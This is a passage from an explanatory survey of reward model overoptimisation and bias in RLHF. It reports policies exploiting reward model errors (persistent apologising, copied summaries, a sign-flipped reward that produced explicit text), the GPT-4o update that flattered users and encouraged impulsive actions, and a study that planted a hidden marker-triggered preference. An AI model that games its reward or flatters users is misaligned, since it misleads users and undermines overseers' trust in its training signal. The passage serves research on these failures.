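Overoptimisation also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to direct alignment methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### The size of the reward model and of its data set

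With 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for all sizes, so a larger proxy model didn't make early progress faster, but progress continued for longer.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

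Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, barely below the chance level of 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and produced a substantially better gold score.

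The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is specific to this experiment and isn't a general minimum. Larger reward models did not cross it with much less data, which Gao and colleagues say contradicts other findings inside OpenAI. The threshold would presumably be lower with stronger base models and higher with noisy human labels. The experiment also provided weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size, but results vary with the random seed, so validation loss is an unreliable guide for a single model.

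### How a policy finds the errors

Part of the shortfall comes from ordinary bad luck in selection. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Among responses that score $s$ points above average, the average advantage in true quality is

$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and the reward model's error vary equally across responses, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Selecting more strongly for high scores still improves quality, but half as fast as the score rises. Errors of this kind can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training pairs, for which the relation between score and quality no longer holds.

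The process starts when the reward model learns that some feature goes with winning responses. The feature may have accompanied quality in the training pairs, as length often does. The policy then happens to use the feature in a context that the pairs don't cover, and the reward model extrapolates and gives the response a high score. The optimisation algorithm makes that response more likely, so the next batch contains more like it, including some with a more extreme version of the feature, which score higher still. The reward model is frozen and nobody labels the new responses, so nothing corrects the error.

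A rewarded feature can spread quickly through a policy's responses. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's responses have the feature, which is about five in a batch of 512. If each update raises the odds of the feature by 20%, about half of the responses have it after 25 updates and about 99% after 50. The InstructGPT run had 500 batches. Sampling and reinforcement are enough to cause this increase, even if the policy has no information about how the reward model works.

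Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy apologised persistently because this earned inflated rewards, and the run collapsed.

They don't trace the error to particular pairs. One plausible explanation is that apologies in preference data mostly appear in polite refusals of harmful requests, which annotators rightly prefer. If hardly any pairs compare a needless apology with a direct answer, the reward model has little data from which to learn to treat the two situations differently. This is a single example without measurements, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

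### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

The most thorough test of this question is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

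The team applied best-of-16 with 113 reward models to the outputs of Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and measured performance on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tests was 0.87. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good guide to best-of-n performance, at least with as few as 16 samples.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model against 17 of their own reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but every reward model that suited the policy and had a benchmark accuracy between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same result as DPO, so higher accuracy within that range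 made practically no difference.

The team reported the best checkpoint of each run, which may partly explain the plateau. If quality falls earlier in training with a weaker reward model, reporting the best checkpoint hides that decline.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the policies that performed worst relative to the reward models' rank. Malik and colleagues had built these reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu series. Both derive from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training, yet performance dropped significantly. Weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the trained reward model.

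*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Overlap between benchmarks and training data may contribute, but the PPO experiments suggest that even an uncontaminated benchmark would not measure how well a reward model suits a particular policy.

It is also uncertain whether a policy would exploit a language model acting as a judge more slowly than an ordinary reward model. On the mathematics questions of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8%, and the best overall reward model, a Skywork model, scored 77.6%. On questions about whether a response stays on topic, Gemini scored 80.5% and Skywork 98.4%. These scores measure only accuracy, and Malik and colleagues ran PPO with ordinary reward models, not with judges.

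### When scores barely vary

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives one reason why a reward model's accuracy can be misleading. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, raise or lower the probability of each response according to how far its score is from the average for that prompt. If four responses score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their probabilities barely change, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking.

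The paper proves this as a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to increases in true quality as well as in the learned score.

To test this, the researchers used a published reward model as the ground truth and trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs containing UltraFeedback responses from other models. They put all the reward models on a common scale, so the differences in variance below don't just reflect different units.

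| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51. The second correlation is negative partly because the compressed model was included, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from so few reward models.

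In the first few passes, some learned reward models improved the policy faster than the ground-truth reward did. But with longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up learning even when the scores are wrong. In a further experiment with four published reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it had the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but its inaccuracy kept this from producing a larger gain in true reward.

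Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give widely different scores to one model's typical responses and nearly identical scores to another's. In the same experiment, the best of the four reward models depended on the policy being trained. This is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding about lineage, though neither team showed that low variance caused the drop in performance there. A developer can measure reward variance before training, without new labels, by sampling several responses per prompt and scoring them with the reward model.

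### KL limits and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point, for example with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

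Stopping early works only if the developer knows where the peak is. The reward model's score doesn't show this, so people have to judge samples from several checkpoints. The two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a run with a small policy, which takes less compute, might help locate the peak for a larger one.

A strong KL penalty also reduces performance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the gold-model design with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. With a single reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation in PPO, but the final policy was significantly worse than the best policy the team obtained by other means.

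Penalising one known symptom is even less effective. In the study of direct alignment methods, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. If their errors differ, a response that exploits one of them will get an ordinary score from the others. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

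$$R = \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k) - \lambda \, \text{variance}(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

Suppose five reward models give one response the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second response 1.5. The average favours the first response, 2.0 to 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and its penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0, so both cautious rules favour the second.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. The paper measured these gains at the end of optimisation, when the gold score under a single reward model had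 already fallen from its peak, so they would be smaller against a single model with well-timed early stopping.

In PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times larger. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and the exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

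Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If each reward model has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$ and all share an error with variance $\tau^2$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k$. If both variances are 1, going from one model to five reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of models brings it below 1. Penalising disagreement doesn't help either, because the shared error is the same in every model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

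*Helping or Herding?* found such shared errors in practice. The researchers pretrained five base models with different random seeds and built 25 reward models from them. When one reward model selected responses, others from the same base model also overestimated their quality, while those from other base models scored them significantly lower. Ensembles of separately pretrained models were therefore more robust, but they take far more computation to build.

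Even those ensembles did not prevent some errors. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble had all learned from the same preference pairs. When the pairs lack a kind of response or contain a consistent bias, every model can make the same error, so an ensemble is least useful against errors caused by a narrow data set.

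The lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless if each reward model adds its own arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* dealt with this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate reward models in PPO. This seems to conflict with the finding that separate pretraining matters, but the gold model belonged to the same OPT family as the proxy, so the experiment may have missed errors that come from that family's pretraining.

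### Fresh labels and updated reward models

New comparisons of the policy's current responses address the cause, because they add training data in the regions the policy has moved into. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 7.4$, two rounds would raise it from 0.74 to 1.25.

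That is a prediction rather than a measurement. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Repeating the rounds also improves only the part of the curve governed by $\beta$, so the losses from selecting on random error remain.

In the table of reward variances, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy ones raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance, but accuracy on other models' responses fell by 13 points. The half-and-half mixture kept most of both advantages. The policy's responses change during training, so on-policy pairs from the start of training may also become outdated.

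Huang and colleagues tried to update the reward model continuously without collecting labels. Their method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, which gives it information about how the policy is changing. After each policy update, they use the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preference pair to train a small part of the reward model.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The method seems to need the activations, because the win rate on summaries fell to 66.9% when the team updated only the reward model's output layer on its own predictions.

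The method's weakness is that its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If a needless apology gets the highest score in its group, the method records it as the preferred response and trains the reward model to score apologies even higher. The activations may counteract this, because in Huang and colleagues' tests, responses that exploited the reward model had clearly different activations from normal ones. But the team had sorted those responses by hand, and the training procedure includes no such check. A single human label comparing the apology with a direct answer would supply the missing information.

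## Audits of published reward models

Many developers publish their reward models for anyone to download. Auditors can use these models to score any response to any prompt without seeing the preference data they were trained on. Most audits change one feature of a response, such as its length or dialect, and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't. This finds only the biases someone thought to test. Scoring every possible answer avoids this problem, but it works only for very short answers.

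### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model picks its tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which is small enough to test in full: about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score. Unlike sampling, this method, which they call exhaustive token search, is certain to find the best- and worst-scoring one-token answers.

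One audit tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Two shared a developer and preference data but had different base models. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also rated "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

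The two rankings differed even more at the bottom. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about murder and rape, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of program code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, including "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. The search could find this bias without anyone suspecting it in advance. Christian and colleagues think the models learned to mark down the words themselves because they appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety data. Poor documentation of the training data made this hard to confirm.

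The human ranking came from EloEverything, a website where visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model and the visitors agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs (Kendall's τ = 0.29), while two reward models agreed on about 78% (τ = 0.55). The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models on average ranked it around 6,600th. The visitors aren't a representative sample and they also saw pictures, so not every difference is a reward model's error. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to dismiss, because developers use them for the same purpose and all ten did well on the same benchmark.

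### Values inherited from the base model

Most of the ten reward models scored common English words above rare ones, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. Base models, however, are trained to predict text, which favours common words. Reward models with the same base model also tended to rank tokens similarly. But the three highest-ranked models in the sample all used Gemma, so it was hard to separate the influence of the base model from that of general quality.

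Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, retested the same ten models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and recorded where each model ranked the dictionary's words.

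When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that scored certain words highly regardless of the prompt would not have shown this reversal. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten also favoured communion, but less exclusively, with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

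A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, which suggests a general tendency to score those words highly more than it suggests a value.

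The agency and communion split was already present in the language models before anyone trained them on preferences for a reward model. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the dictionary's nouns, both in the chat versions and in the versions trained only to predict text. They also compared the two families over the whole vocabulary, using the formula for the optimal policy. Solved for the reward, it gives the reward that would turn one language model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

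$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Taken raw, this ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the team multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. If a token's probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9 but the weighted score is only about 0.000003. If it goes from 10% to 60%, the logarithm is 1.8 and the weighted score is 0.63.

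"Freedom" had the highest weighted score of all 85,517 shared tokens when Gemma was the first model and Llama the second, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly widened with model size, so a larger base model from the same family would probably not remove it.

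### How much preference data it takes to override the base model

Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used about 77,000 preference pairs from an earlier Skywork collection, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another source, Unified Feedback.

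In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and then narrowed. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages", and the Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. The run made two passes over the data, so this happened during the first pass, and repeating the same pairs didn't narrow the gap further.

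Training on more preference pairs narrowed the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but the gap closed only at roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the pairs made little difference. A third reward model, based on Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and even the largest data set did not close its gap with the other two. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models also remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

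These results show that a reward model trained on a small data set can keep its base model's leanings. The weights that let a strong base model learn to rank chat answers from about 7,000 pairs also contain those leanings. If few pairs involve a choice between, say, independence and closeness, training does little to change how the model scores such choices. HelpSteer2-Preference has only about half as many pairs as the smallest set in this experiment. A developer who collects a set that small is also choosing a set of values when choosing a base model, and held-out accuracy won't reveal those values if the test pairs leave out the same choices.

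The figure of 100,000 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It rests on a single data set above that size, one contrast between values, and two small base models. The team also trained only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed. Full training might override the base model's influence with less data.

One-word answers may exaggerate the effect as well. Preference data consist mostly of full responses, so a single word is unfamiliar input, and the starting weights probably matter most on such input. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm for finding jailbreaks to search for longer answers with extreme scores. The search found similar patterns, including low scores for "Jews" whether the prompt asked for the greatest thing or the worst. But many of the top answers were ungrammatical strings with emojis that a policy would be unlikely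 to write.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models on longer responses and found that their scores rise or fall with how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models. This suggests that scores for longer text also depend on things other than quality, though it doesn't establish that values carry over into long answers.

### Identity and dialect

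Another experiment traced a bias to the preference data instead. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models on public data, then added short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman", to the start of responses. One data set came from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes determined which comment counted as preferred. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on this set scored the same response higher with "I am a woman" than without it in 98.8% of cases.

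The statement also outweighed the content of many answers:

| Better answer begins with | Worse answer begins with | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | Nothing added | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman" | Nothing added | 88.0% |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | 69.9% |
| Nothing added | "I am a woman" | 61.1% |

When both answers began with the same statement, accuracy hardly changed. A test that treats all responses alike would therefore miss the problem.

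Kumar and colleagues asked six base models directly which response was better, and each had its own preferences among the statements. After training on the Reddit data, all six had much the same preferences, ranking "woman" above "man" and, less consistently, "black" above the other racial labels. Reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose responses come from a chatbot, instead preferred responses with no statement. The team concludes that the bias comes mainly from the data.

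This seems to contradict the finding that leanings survive training on 77,000 pairs, since the Reddit sets contain only on the order of 10,000 examples each. The two findings could both be true if the number of relevant pairs matters more than the total. Reddit users presumably often mention who they are when they give advice, and a chatbot rarely does, so either data set can teach a reward model how to treat personal statements, whereas few pairs in a general collection contrast freedom with love. Kumar and colleagues also corrected the bias with targeted data, by adding three copies of each pair with randomly chosen statements in front of the responses. This made accuracy much less sensitive to the statements and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

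Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 published reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rules to change the grammar and spelling of 1,843 RewardBench examples that contained no computer code. They kept the same response marked as preferred in each example, assuming the changes left the meaning intact. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

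Some individual errors were serious. Given a request in mainstream English for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model correctly scored the refusal higher than the response that gave the PIN. When the same request left out the verb "is", as speakers of the dialect often do, the model scored the response that gave the PIN higher.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matched texts in mainstream English and African American Language. All 17 models scored the mainstream version of the RewardBench responses higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 matched pairs written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream English texts higher, nine scored the African American Language texts higher, and two showed no significant difference.

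The human-written texts are mostly social media posts with no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model, so the results on them don't refute the first result. Speakers of the dialect rated the respelled sentences in the rule-based translations as only moderately natural, and one translated response contains "uploat" for "upload", which looks like a typing error. A reward model that penalizes misspellings would be less accurate on such text whatever the dialect. Introducing the same number of misspellings into mainstream English would help show whether the misspellings or the dialect caused the loss of accuracy. So far there is good evidence that these models judge altered text less accurately, but only weak evidence that they score text lower because of the dialect itself.

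### Length, jargon, flattery and hedging

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, so that they could separate the effect of style from that of quality. The model first rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority choices with those of four published reward models, all trained on the earlier Skywork collection.

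The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models thus showed almost no overall preference about jargon, which people clearly disliked. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is no better than chance. They also preferred vague responses, which touch on many points without detail, about 61% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

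The reward models' strong preference for lists was close to people's own. The models chose responses formatted as lists 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only 12.6% of those pairs. They chose flattering responses slightly less often than people, who picked them about half the time. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose flattery 75–85% of the time, so replacing a reward model with a judge could increase the bias toward flattery.

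In a sample of the training data, annotators had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on 750 pairs with jargon added to the worse response, along with 250 examples from a chatbot-comparison site. This reduced the models' disagreement with people over jargon by 17 points. Similar training with 1,000 altered pairs reduced disagreement over vague responses by 23 points, and the average RewardBench score hardly changed. For length, lists and flattery, the changes in disagreement were too small to distinguish from chance. A small number of well-chosen pairs can therefore reduce some biases in a finished model, provided those biases have been identified.

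Such results also go out of date. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against length bias, did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one. These included Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series, successors to the models that favoured length in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task as well as the model.

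All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one stated without hedging higher, although users need the opposite. The team could reduce the length and hedging biases by removing one direction from the network's internal vectors, but this method did not work for flattery or sensitivity to style.

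Researchers have begun to automate the search for biases nobody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 response pairs and tested them by altering the responses. Six recurring features remained after this check, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed as numbers. The method depends less on an auditor's imagination, but it can find only features that occur in the sampled pairs.

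### From biased scores to a biased policy

In theory, even a small bias in a reward model could have a large effect on the responses users see. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by $b$ points, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds relative to the other by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by a factor of 148 when $\beta = 0.02$, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical labelling bias, and notes that nobody has yet measured the size of its effect in real systems.

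Actual training runs stop well short of the optimal policy, and one experiment found that they weaken a bias. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted an artificial preference in the feedback data for responses with a distinctive pattern, such as a short series of emojis, when a document contained a rare marker. The marked examples made up 1% of the data. They trained 50 policies with access to the documents and 50 without, then tested whether the marker raised the probability of the pattern.

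The policies picked up the reward model's bias, but only slightly. On a question-answering task, the test identified 67% of the affected policies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On meeting summaries, it identified 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning passes on a reward model's biases in weakened form. That may not hold for all biases, since this one affected few prompts and involved a pattern that a policy would rarely produce by chance. A reward model that prefers long answers can give extra reward on almost every prompt, for responses the policy already writes.

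*BiasReducer* (2026) provides more direct evidence about common biases. It edited a reward model based on Mistral 7B to reduce its biases, and trained two small language models with the original scores and with the edited ones. The edited scores led to policies that were less verbose and less flattering but similar in quality, so the policies trained with the original scores must have picked up at least part of the reward model's bias.

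Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may turn to another feature that the reward model overrates. An audit on a fixed set of responses can't detect this, because the new behaviour appears only in text the policy writes after the correction. The paper proves that auditors can distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another bias if they measure the trained policy's responses and track features other than the corrected one.

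## Cases reported by developers

Auditors start from a reward model and look for biases in its scores, but developers sometimes notice odd behaviour in a language model first and then trace it to the reward, or to the human judgements behind the reward. They have published only a handful of such accounts, the oldest from 2019.

### Copied summaries and a reversed reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on two kinds of task. The easier kind was to continue a book excerpt in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Annotators saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. After 5,000 of these choices, people preferred the policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Policies trained on 20,000 choices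 were hardly better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained on 5,000. GPT-2 could probably already tell cheerful text from gloomy text, so the reward model had little left to learn.

Training a policy to summarise Reddit posts and news articles took up to 60,000 choices by annotators. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. Annotators liked these summaries, and the right-hand column below gives the share of comparisons that the policy won against each alternative.

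| Alternative | Sentences copied from source (Reddit / news) | Policy preferred (Reddit / news) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 97% / 80% |
| The same, then trained on annotators' choices | 6% / 30% | 80% / 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 1% / 3% | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 100% / 100% | 45% / 40% |

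Pure copying was the only alternative that beat the policy. The instructions told annotators to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the source, but did not mention copying. Annotators wanted to work quickly, and they could check a copied sentence at a glance. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post on the project, describes the annotators' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it".

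Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But accuracy can't explain why annotators preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones, which the researchers found were also accurate and conveyed the main message better.

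The agreement rates also suggest that the annotators were applying a different standard, not just making random mistakes. Guessing among the four options in each choice would give 25% agreement.

| Task | Between annotators | Between researchers | Between a researcher and an annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerfulness | 38% | 62% | 44% |
| Reddit summaries | 46% | 61% | 38% |

If both groups had the same standard and the researchers were just more careful, agreement across the groups should fall between the rates of agreement within each group. It does for cheerfulness, but for summaries it is lower than both. Some of these estimates have a margin of error of 5 points. Collecting more choices from the same annotators would only have trained the reward model to match their standard more precisely.

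Ziegler and colleagues didn't catch the shortcut in time because they were collecting labels during training. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, so quality checks often found problems only after a run had finished. The team planned to collect data in batches instead, which would leave time to inspect it. They also suggested asking annotators to describe or correct a summary's faults, since people may find it easier to agree on whether a fault is real than on which summary is best.

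Another failure in the same project came from a bug in the code, not from the labels. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards the continuations that annotators would like least. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Together, the two reversals kept the text close to natural language while making its content as bad as possible. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

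The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it was over. They proposed letting any annotator halt training, as Toyota workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord. The KL penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but did not prevent it from being offensive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account of a product failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

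OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

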